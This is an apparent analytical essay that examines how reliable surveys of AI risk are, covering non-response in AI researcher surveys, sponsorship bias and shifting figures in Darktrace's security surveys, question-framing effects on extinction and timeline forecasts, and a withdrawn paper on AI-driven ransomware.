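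Mitchell's reason for not answering biases the results little unless busy people hold different views, and the figures for highly cited researchers suggest that they don't. Dietterich's reason is a bigger problem because it is linked to an opinion about the subject. The check on respondents who had thought little about AI's impacts can't detect this problem, because it excludes people who took part out of worry but doesn't add researchers who thought hard about the danger, dismissed it and didn't respond.

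Nobody knows how many researchers declined because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, Grace's team gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited did so, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objection was that the survey drew attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones, and another was that it served as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace thinks opinions might account for about 10% of non-response, though she considers even that unlikely.

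Suppose that she is right about the 10%, that all of these people would have put the chance below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The true share at 5% or more would then be 53% instead of 58%, and the median would still be 5%. For the share to fall to 41%, concerned researchers would have to be twice as likely as others to answer an invitation that didn't mention risk. The true share is therefore probably between 40% and 60%, but this is a judgment about how people react to emails, which the data can't prove.

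An earlier survey is a reason not to rely on the exact median. Grace and colleagues report that Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers in 2019, and 524 (20%) responded. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Non-response might explain part of the gap between the two surveys' medians, but so might their dates or other differences.

Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to test whether the extra recruits answer differently. The 2024 round might also help, but its results don't appear to have been published, though Grace described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. The latest published answers in the series are therefore from October 2023, and AI has changed so much since then that they may no longer describe what researchers think.

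### A larger survey with fewer replies

A bigger sample can come with a worse response rate. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses collected in the summer of 2024, about 50% more than Grace's team received. The researchers emailed a random selection of 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted on a popular preprint server, where papers appear before peer review. They sent two reminders and offered no payment.

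O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace reports 4% for the same survey. Both are correct, because the higher rate includes everyone who started the survey and the lower one includes only the responses analysed. The team kept only completed surveys in which the respondent had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which excluded about a fifth of completed surveys.

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
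|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 (working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as responses | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The comparison slightly favors Grace's survey, because her team excluded addresses that failed and O'Donovan and colleagues don't mention doing so. The gap is still large on every line.

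O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction, so the share worried about losing control of AI is somewhat higher than 3%. The team presents the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets.

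This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, since a researcher can worry most about criminals and still see a 5% chance of extinction. But non-response could bias the 3% at least as much as the 5% median. The open question drew 3,718 non-blank answers, from under 4% of the people invited, so in the worst case the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Grace also criticises the team for not reporting any attempt to measure non-response bias. If the low response rate is a reason to reject the 5%, it is also a reason to reject the 3%.

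O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group than Grace's team did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, but only 23% of respondents came from industry or government. Of those who named a country, 8% worked in China, which is probably well below its share of the world's AI researchers. The survey was available only in English, and everyone invited had published in English.

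Non-response is less likely to explain a result that appears in both surveys, because the teams recruited different people in different ways. In 2023, more respondents reported substantial or extreme concern about false information than about any other scenario. It was also one of the three harms that O'Donovan's respondents most often picked from a list, along with the use of data without consent and cybercrime. Researchers' worry about misinformation is therefore better established than either survey's figure for extinction, although both samples could still share a bias.

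### False and careless answers in commercial panels

Both academic teams at least knew they were writing to people who had published AI research. A company that buys answers from a commercial panel usually relies on members to report their own jobs, and members have a reason to lie if only people in certain jobs get the reward.

Surveys of people in rare jobs are especially vulnerable to impostors. If a panel of 100,000 people includes 100 real chief information security officers, and just 1% of the other members claim that job to get into a survey, there will be 999 impostors. Even if all 100 real officers take part, 91% of the respondents claiming the job will be impostors. Checking employment records or asking a few technical questions would remove many of them, but readers can't assume that a pollster did this unless the report describes it.

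False answers are common enough in some opt-in samples to matter. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people and Hispanic adults* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In another opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same statement to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed. These surveys covered the general public, and a firm that specialises in surveying executives may check its members more carefully.

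Careless answers distort estimates of rare events the most. Suppose 2% of companies have lost money to a deepfake of an executive's voice, and 10% of respondents click "yes" or "no" at random to finish quickly. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. If the true rate were 50%, the same random clicking would leave the result unchanged. Careless respondents alone can therefore produce a surprisingly high figure for a new kind of AI attack, and a larger sample from the same panel would not correct the error.

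## Does it matter that security vendors pay for many of the surveys?

Security vendors run surveys partly to sell their products. Darktrace, whose software uses AI to detect attacks, has published three since 2024. In each, large majorities said that AI-powered attacks were a serious problem and that AI-powered defences helped. A sponsor can get such results without making up any answers, because it chooses the topic, respondents, wording, answer options, headline and which figures to release.

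These choices make an alarming result more likely even in a year when nothing alarming is happening, which weakens the result as evidence. Suppose a vendor asks 20 questions, each with a 10% chance of producing an alarming figure in an ordinary year. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one alarming figure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The real chance would be lower because answers within one survey tend to rise and fall together. Still, a vendor that can pick its headline after seeing the results will usually find an alarming figure.

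### Darktrace's 2026 survey

The topic of the 2026 survey matched a product Darktrace was about to sell. In a press release of 3 February, *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026), Darktrace reported that 76% of respondents were worried about AI agents in their organisation and launched a product for monitoring those agents. It presented the product as a response to the survey, but respondents had answered only two to four months earlier, so the company was probably already developing the product when it wrote the questions. The worry may still be real, but a survey about stolen passwords might have found just as much worry about those.

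The table shows some of the threat results from Darktrace's *How AI is reshaping The Threat Landscape* (2026) alongside results about remedies from Darktrace's *How AI is reshaping cybersecurity tools* (2026).

| The threat | Share | The remedy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-powered threats already have a significant impact on us | 73% | AI-powered security tools significantly improve our defences | 96% |
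| They are forcing us to upgrade our defences significantly | 92% | We prefer new security features as part of a broader platform | 93% |
| AI makes malware significantly more sophisticated and successful | 87% | AI has its greatest impact in detecting threats and anomalies | 72% |
| We are not adequately prepared | 46% | Adding AI-powered tools is a top priority | 65% |

Darktrace sells an AI-powered platform that detects anomalies, so every result on the right supports its sales pitch. The 96% is also weaker than it looks, because 51% agreed only "somewhat". Strong agreement fell from 56% among CISOs to 47% among IT managers, 30% among security architects and 25% among threat analysts. CISOs may see benefits that analysts miss, but they also choose the tools and have to justify the cost.

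The mix of respondents therefore affects the result. If the four groups had equal weight, strong agreement would be about 40% instead of 45%, while total agreement would still be 95%. If Darktrace had surveyed only analysts, it could have kept the same headline, but a much smaller share of respondents would have strongly agreed.

Some statements also lacked a "don't know" option. Darktrace's charts for the statements about tools and preparedness show only four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The previous edition, *State of AI Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), used the same four for the statement that AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact, so respondents who couldn't tell had no way to say so. Yet the same report called it "all but impossible" to determine whether an attack is AI-powered.

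A survey question can also contain the sponsor's argument. Darktrace, which sells products that combine several types of AI, asked respondents in *State of AI Cyber Security 2024* (2024) whether they agreed that generative AI alone would not greatly improve protection against new threats and that other types of AI were needed too. Most (86%) agreed. But when respondents picked the three types of AI they expected to affect security most, they chose generative AI most often (57%). Darktrace acknowledged that these results seem to conflict and suggested that respondents see generative AI as most useful in combination with other types. That may be so, but people also tend to agree with statements put to them.

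### How 76% became 92%

In February, Darktrace reported that 76% of respondents were worried about AI agents. In March, it published *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a blog post with 92% in the headline. Both figures seem to come from the same question. The chart in Darktrace's *How AI is reshaping the attack surface* (2026) shows that 15% were extremely concerned, 30% very concerned and 32% moderately concerned, which adds up to 76% or 77% depending on rounding. Adding the next group, 16%, gives about 92%. The chart labels that group only "Not", which may be short for something like "not very".

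A reader could therefore see the same answers reported as 45%, 76% or 92% of security professionals being concerned, depending on the cut-off. Darktrace also muddled the cut-off elsewhere on the page. Its industry charts show between 66% and 87% of respondents in five industries as "extremely or very concerned" about agents, far above the 45% for the whole sample. The industry figures probably include people who were moderately concerned.

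Darktrace discloses little that would help readers judge this. Its methodology page gives the sample size (1,540), the dates, the number of countries (14) and the name of its research partner, AimPoint Group. It also breaks the sample down by role, industry and company size, but the shares for the six roles add up to 112%. The page omits the questionnaire, how AimPoint found the respondents, how many people it invited, and whether it weighted the answers. Readers therefore can't do the non-response calculations that they can do for the academic surveys of AI researchers.

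### Three editions compared

Darktrace has repeated several questions, which makes it possible to compare years.

| | January 2024 | September 2024 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-powered threats already have a significant impact | 74% | 74% | 73% |
| Not adequately prepared for them | 60% | 45% | 46% |
| AI tools significantly improve defence (strongly agree) | 44% | 50% | 45% |
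| AI tools significantly improve defence (agree at all) | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Prefer a platform to separate products | 88% | 87% | 93% |

The first row hardly changed in 22 months, while AI models improved enormously. Either the effect of AI-powered attacks on these organisations didn't spread, or the question is too imprecise to detect a change, which would make the answers almost useless as evidence.

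Darktrace changed which figure it emphasized from one year to the next. In the 2025 edition, it wrote that the share of professionals who agreed that AI tools help had increased from 44% to 50%. Those figures counted only strong agreement, and total agreement was 95% both times. A year later, strong agreement had fallen back to 45%, and the press release mentioned only total agreement, which was 96%.

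Darktrace's web page for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) also opened with a result from one subgroup, that 78% of CISOs reported a significant impact from AI-powered threats. Among practitioners who handle attacks day to day, the figure was 65%.

In its 2024 summary, Darktrace claimed more than the survey answers supported. It said that 96% of participants considered AI-driven security tools "a must-have", but they had only agreed that such tools significantly improve speed and efficiency. It also reported that 15% thought traditional tools could detect and block AI-powered threats, against 71% who were confident in AI-powered tools. The 15% included only those who were "extremely confident" in traditional tools. In total, 51% were at least fairly confident in them, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 71%.

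Some mistakes don't help the company and are more easily explained by carelessness than by salesmanship. The 2025 edition put the previous year's share of unprepared organisations at 72%, but the 2024 edition had reported 60% for all respondents and 72% for security administrators. The error made the improvement look like 27 points instead of 15, and a vendor that sells on fear would have little reason to exaggerate an improvement. The 2025 edition also labelled 37% of respondents "somewhat prepared" but counted them among the 45% who were unprepared. The 2026 edition describes the same people as those who "somewhat agree" that they are *not* prepared, which fits the 2024 wording better.

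Journalists then added more errors. TechRadar's *AI-powered cyber threats are becoming the biggest worry for businesses everywhere* first attributed the 78% to CISOs, then gave it as the result for all 1,500 or so respondents. MSSP Alert, a trade site, described the 2026 sample as "more than 1,500 CISOs", although only 29% (about 450 people) were security chiefs or other senior executives. In May 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, republished the blog post with the 92% headline. It credited Darktrace, but readers may still take a figure on a non-profit's website for independent research.

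### Does sponsorship change the results?

In a proper test, a vendor and an independent body would each commission a survey asking similar people the same question in the same year. The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey would be a good model for the independent survey because it selects businesses at random instead of relying on volunteers.

The nearest comparison to Darktrace's 96% is a 2026 survey by SANS, which sells security training. According to WICPA's *Survey* (2026), a summary by an accountants' association, 63% of practitioners in the SANS survey reported significant shortcomings of AI in detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% the year before. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 59% would have said both that AI significantly helps and that it has significant shortcomings, and they could be right on both counts. Darktrace asked about the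 benefits and SANS asked what went wrong, so the contrast shows how much the choice of question matters, but not whether people answer a vendor differently.

SANS has some ties to vendors too. Matt Bromiley, who wrote *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026), works for the security company Prophet Security, and another vendor, Backslash, hosts a copy of the report. ISC2, a professional association that certifies security staff, co-sponsored CyberEdge's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026) with vendors such as SentinelOne and Rubrik. Having many sponsors makes it harder for any one of them to steer a survey towards its own product, but they all benefit if companies spend more on security.

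Medicine has better evidence on the effects of sponsorship. Reviews of large numbers of drug trials have found that those paid for by manufacturers tend to report more favourable results than others. The methods of influence are similar, since a manufacturer can choose a weak comparison drug or publish only its successful trials. These findings are a reason to expect some bias in vendor surveys, but they don't provide a way to correct for it. Drug reviewers can compare many trials of similar drugs and use public registries to help spot results that a company has not reported. Security surveys rarely share a question and have no such registry.

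A security vendor can also use almost any survey result to promote its products, whereas a drug company needs a particular one. The vendor can cite a finding that 60% of organisations feel unprepared as evidence that they need better tools, and a later fall to 45% as evidence that the tools are working.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

In April 2025, the MIT Sloan School of Management published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Two of its four authors worked at the cybersecurity company Safe Security. The paper attributed 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 to criminals who use AI. Its executive summary turned this into the claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

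Siegel and colleagues got the figure by labelling eight criminal groups as users of AI and counting every attack by those groups. The eight totals, from LockBit's 815 attacks down to Funksec's 74, add up to exactly 2,272, which is 80.83% of 2,811. All 815 of LockBit's attacks would have counted even if the group had used AI only to write a single email. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the cited source was a web page warning that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the study period. Without Akira, the share falls to 70%.

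The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan removed the paper and promised an update. Michael Siegel replied that the main points were that criminals were using AI more and that someone should find a way to measure this. These points are far more modest than the claim in the executive summary.

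Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* relays a complaint that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board while the company funded the collaboration. Nobody has shown that the money caused the error, and academics without sponsors also make bad classifications. But the case is a reason not to treat a university's name as proof of independence. Critics could find the flaw because the paper listed the groups and their attack counts. They would have had no such list to check if Safe Security had instead polled 1,500 managers on whether AI drives most ransomware.

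### What vendors can offer

Vendors can pay for surveys that few academics could afford, and they reach people who seldom respond to unsolicited requests. Darktrace's 2026 sample included about 450 senior executives. Darktrace also repeats its questions, and the results don't always give cause for alarm. The share of organisations that felt unprepared fell by a quarter in 2024 and has barely risen since. Vendors could also ask for predictions that can be checked later, as the security companies Cylance and BlackBerry did when they asked whether an AI-enabled attack would happen within a year.

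Security vendors' best evidence may come from their customers' networks. In November 2026, Darktrace described three investigations into attacks linked to ARTEX, an open-source tool that lets AI agents carry out much of a break-in. It gave dates, server addresses and the attackers' actions, which other defenders can look for in their records, and it said it had only moderate confidence that one set of attacks was linked to China. An account like this is much more informative than the percentage of managers who tell a survey they are worried.

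A vendor still decides which of these observations to publish, and it sees only its own customers. The February press release reported that unusual uploads to generative AI services had risen by 39% in one month. Without figures for other months, a reader can't tell whether the rise was part of a trend.

### Non-commercial surveys have funders too

People who pay for surveys about extinction from AI may also hope for a particular answer. Grace agrees that funding is a reasonable concern in general but doubts that it affected her surveys of AI researchers. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to create bias.

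This is a good answer to the charge that her team bent the results, but a funder can influence which questions get asked just by supporting people who already consider extinction worth asking about. Grace doesn't name her funders in her reply, which makes this influence harder to judge.

Her survey is still much easier to check than Darktrace's. Her team publishes its response rate, tests several wordings of important questions and keeps the questions almost identical from year to year. It also asked half of the respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. Anyone who suspects that the funders' views shaped the survey can look for the effect in the wording, the order of the questions or the list of people invited. Darktrace's readers can't do the same without the full questionnaire and an account of how the company found its respondents.

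## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Grace and colleagues gave different versions of the same question to randomly chosen groups of researchers. With groups of several hundred people, a big gap between the answers must come mostly from the wording. When the versions mean the same thing, such a gap is called a framing effect. Some of these gaps were decades wide, while others were close to zero.

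### Every task or every occupation

In one version of a question about AI progress, respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be about the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

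Grace and colleagues don't know why the two versions produced different answers. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation may well give a later date for all jobs. The team could test this by putting the same questions before the task version.

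The team also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others estimated the probability of reaching it within three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For the task milestone, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

Those figures come from curves the team fitted to the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw medians, some of which appear below.

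| Milestone | Asked for a year: time until a 50% chance | Asked for a probability: chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% |

Depending on how the question was worded, a journalist could cite survey support for a 50%, 30% or 2% chance that machines will be able to do all human work within 20 years.

The same effect appeared for a single familiar job, so the vagueness of "all human work" can't be the whole explanation. Researchers asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first survey in the series, had already reported this effect in all the survey's forecasting questions. It also reported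 that there was no clear guidance on which version produces more accurate forecasts.

Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six of the seven gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers to both versions of the question, which, along with other changes to the analysis, gives a 50% chance by 2073. A single date is harder to cherry-pick, but this one is a compromise between two forecasts that can't both be right, and a third version would probably change the date again. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable". Publishing both dates seems more honest, even if most people will quote only one.

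Comparing answers to the same wording across years avoids part of the problem. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, so researchers clearly came to expect faster progress. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Anyone who saw only one version would not have known that the two dates had moved in opposite directions.

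### Three questions about extinction

The answers about human extinction were much steadier. Each researcher received one of three versions, and the table gives the results for 2023.

| What researchers gave a probability for | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
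| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second version describes one way the first could come true, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. A more specific story can seem more probable because it is easier to imagine.

The mistake here is smaller than it looks from the medians. People answer in round numbers, so a rise from 47% to 51% in the share answering at least 10% moved the median from 5% to 10%. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, a four-point difference could be chance.

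The three versions are also worded almost identically, which limits what their agreement can prove. All of them asked for a percentage and combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. Grace counts combining the two outcomes among the survey's weaknesses, since nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the researchers had said.

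### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

A more drastic change of format greatly changed the answers given by members of the public. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the experiment in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). His team recruited several hundred people online and asked them how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

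The team then asked the same people again, after showing them eight or ten examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The estimate fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government weighing the cost of prevention would make very different decisions depending on which figure it used.

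The experiment introduced the examples and the new format together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One pointed out that people mostly see odds used for long shots such as lotteries, and percentages for things like elections, where the chances are rarely tiny. Another expected the examples to matter more. An experiment with four groups, using each format with and without examples, would show the effect of each change.

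A follow-up by Karger's team suggests that the examples influenced the answers at least somewhat. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", in which case 1 in 15 million partly reflects the team's choice of examples.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a weaker effect on both, because the experts had mostly formed their views in advance and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a much weaker effect could still be huge. If researchers' answers fell by a factor of 750 instead of 750,000, their 5% estimate would become 1 in 15,000.

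Grace doubts that the experiment undermines her results. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10% or more, and they probably didn't all mean something minuscule. She knows of only one experiment that has found such an effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. She adds that if the effect were widespread and lasting, people who thought about a risk for longer would often lower their estimates as they came across other rare events. But the researchers who had thought most about AI's social impacts gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

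Grace's first two arguments would also have applied to the public, who likewise gave a median of 5% before dropping to 1 in 15 million, so they can't show that researchers would stick to their percentages. The comparison with researchers who had thought more about AI is better evidence, although people who worry about AI probably also think about it most. Grace is right that there is no more reason to believe the lower figure than the higher one, but we still have no good way to choose between them.

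The survey also measured researchers' concern without asking for probabilities. It presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the researchers who saw it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Confusion about small probabilities can't explain that answer, so the survey supports the claim that many researchers take the dangers of advanced AI seriously better than it supports any calculation that uses the 5%.

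Karger's team hopes to find better question formats by testing them on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. In the meantime, Karger advises people to test a decision against different estimates, such as 0.3% and 3%, and to be much less confident in it if it changes.

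### What critics said about the extinction questions

The critics Scientific American interviewed objected mainly to the researcher survey's assumptions. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, pointed out that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

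Dietterich is right that an answer based on an assumption isn't a forecast. A researcher who thinks such machines have a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing an extremely bad outcome if they do, puts the overall chance of that outcome at only 3%. But the three extinction questions didn't include the assumption, and their medians were no lower. However, these questions came at the end of the survey, so some researchers may still have had the assumption in mind. Respondents could also answer 0%, and a median of zero would have been hard to present as alarming.

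Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions didn't explain how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of. One version did mention a loss of control and another set a limit of 100 years, but neither described a sequence of events that an expert could examine. Two researchers who both answer 5% may therefore be thinking of different disasters.

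Van Erven also worried that vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers more precise. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit properly.

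Some researchers suspected that the survey's funders had influenced its framing. Grace and colleagues name them as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Scientific American, Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answered the charge of bias by pointing to her earlier article setting out the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

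### How a vote share became a probability

Grace's team varied its wording on purpose, but the Forecasting Research Institute did so by accident in the first report on LEAP. On average, the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" in a vote at the end of 2030. The main text presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, while a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid progress".

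An example close to one by titotal shows how an expert's forecast of a panel's vote can differ from the probability the expert gives to the event itself. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote share is 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 35%. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so 35% is the expert's best answer, although neither outcome would produce a vote of 35%. If the institute scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

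Under the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% must believe that the chance of rapid progress is (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20), or about 5%. If the expert expects a more reliable panel, in which 95% recognise rapid progress and 5% see it where there is none, the same answer implies a 20% chance. We therefore can't infer much from the published average about what experts believed unless we also know how well they expected their colleagues to judge.

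Most panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. Since the institute's own staff mixed up the versions, some panelists probably did too. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the forum where the institute announced its results, spotted the problem, and titotal worked through it with the team, which then corrected the report.

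The institute wanted a question it could score, but Karger also defended the wording on other grounds. Karger argued that a panel deserves more trust than any one member, and that even an expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can give a useful forecast of what colleagues will say. titotal replied that a single question can't separate a respondent's opinion of AI progress from their opinion of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who sees an even chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random.

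The other defence was that the error had little effect on the report because each of its five main findings had several pieces of supporting evidence. That is fair to the report as a whole, but only a handful of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the announcement cited this question twice.

For each scenario, titotal suggested asking how likely it is, how likely it is to get the most votes, and what share of the panel would choose it if the scenario happened. The institute could score the answers to the last two questions.

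### Agreeing, worrying and having to choose

Vendors often ask respondents whether they agree with a statement. Some people tend to agree with almost any statement because agreeing is polite and takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence, or agree-disagree bias.

A pollster can measure the effect of wording by showing half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. In an invented example, 76% of one half agree that AI has made attacks on their company more harmful, and 44% of the other half agree that it has not. These figures add up to 120%, but nobody can sincerely hold both views, so about 20% of respondents must agree with whichever statement they see. Excluding them, the share who think AI has made attacks more harmful is (76 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 70%.

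The bias distorts low results the most. With the same 20% of automatic agreement, a result of 20% would mean that nobody really held the view, 60% would mean that half did, and 96% would mean that 95% did.

Respondents can also interpret vague words differently. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Two linguists who both put the chance at 2% could sincerely give opposite answers if they had different ideas of what counts as plausible.

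Scales of concern have no fixed reference point, so one person's "very concerned" may be another's "moderately concerned". Grace and colleagues compare several polls about AI and jobs. In one, 75% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 47% of the researchers in their own survey had substantial or extreme concern about automation leaving most people economically powerless. They suggest that people consider the more extreme scenarios less likely. But in two other polls of the public, 68% were concerned about "mass unemployment" in one and only 50% about the milder-sounding "replacement of jobs" in the other. The polls also differed in their respondents and answer options, so we can't tell how much of any gap came from the wording.

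Survey answers would be easier to interpret if respondents were also asked about a familiar threat on the same scale. If 92% of security staff are concerned about AI agents and 95% about ransomware, the first figure doesn't show unusual concern about agents. Separate questions about the likelihood and severity of the harm would help even more.

A forced choice is a question without an option such as "don't know" or "none of these". It can be useful because some people choose "don't know" to save effort, and because asking people to pick between two opposing statements avoids their tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown. But people who have no opinion also pick an answer, which is then counted as their opinion.

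LEAP's scenario question was a forced choice too, because panelists had to divide the future vote among slow, moderate and rapid progress. Bouchard complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that having this as the lowest option might push answers towards faster progress. A member of the LEAP team replied that "best matching" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If so, a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects almost no progress or quite a lot.

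### A vendor's question rewritten

Nothing that happens next year could show whether the 92% of Darktrace's respondents who were concerned about AI agents were right. A version of the question that a pollster could check might read:

> What is the probability that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, your organisation will record at least one security incident in which an AI agent it had deployed disclosed confidential data to an unauthorised person, at a cost of $10,000 or more? Answer from 0% to 100%, using decimals if you like, or choose "don't know".

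The resolution criteria would define an AI agent as software that can act in other systems without a person approving each step. An incident would count if it appeared in the organisation's security log by 31 March 2028, and the cost would include staff time, outside fees and fines. The pollster would also ask how many such incidents the organisation had recorded in 2026, as a baseline for judging the forecasts.

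In April 2028, the pollster would contact the same people again. Suppose respondents at 500 organisations had given an average probability of 12%, and 20 of the organisations, or 4%, had recorded an incident. The respondents would have overestimated the rate of recorded incidents threefold, and their Brier scores would show whose forecasts had been closest. Leaks that nobody noticed would not appear in the logs, so the true rate could be higher than 4%. The pollster could also ask a random half of the sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and see which half came closer.

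## Do respondents act as if they believed their answers?

Respondents can report more worry than they feel, even when a question is well worded, because their answers have no consequences for them. One check is revealed concern, which is worry inferred from spending, prices, contracts or conduct instead of survey answers.

The *2026 Agentic AI Security Report*, from the security company Arkose Labs, describes a February 2026 poll of 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organisations. Of these, 97% expected a material security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within 12 months, but their organisations spent an average of only about 6% of their security budgets on this risk. Stevenson's *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*, a post on Arkose's website, calls this a "striking contradiction". Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents*, published by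 a security conference, treats it as a sign that companies don't yet see a "now" problem. A less charitable interpretation is that the respondents didn't mean what they said.

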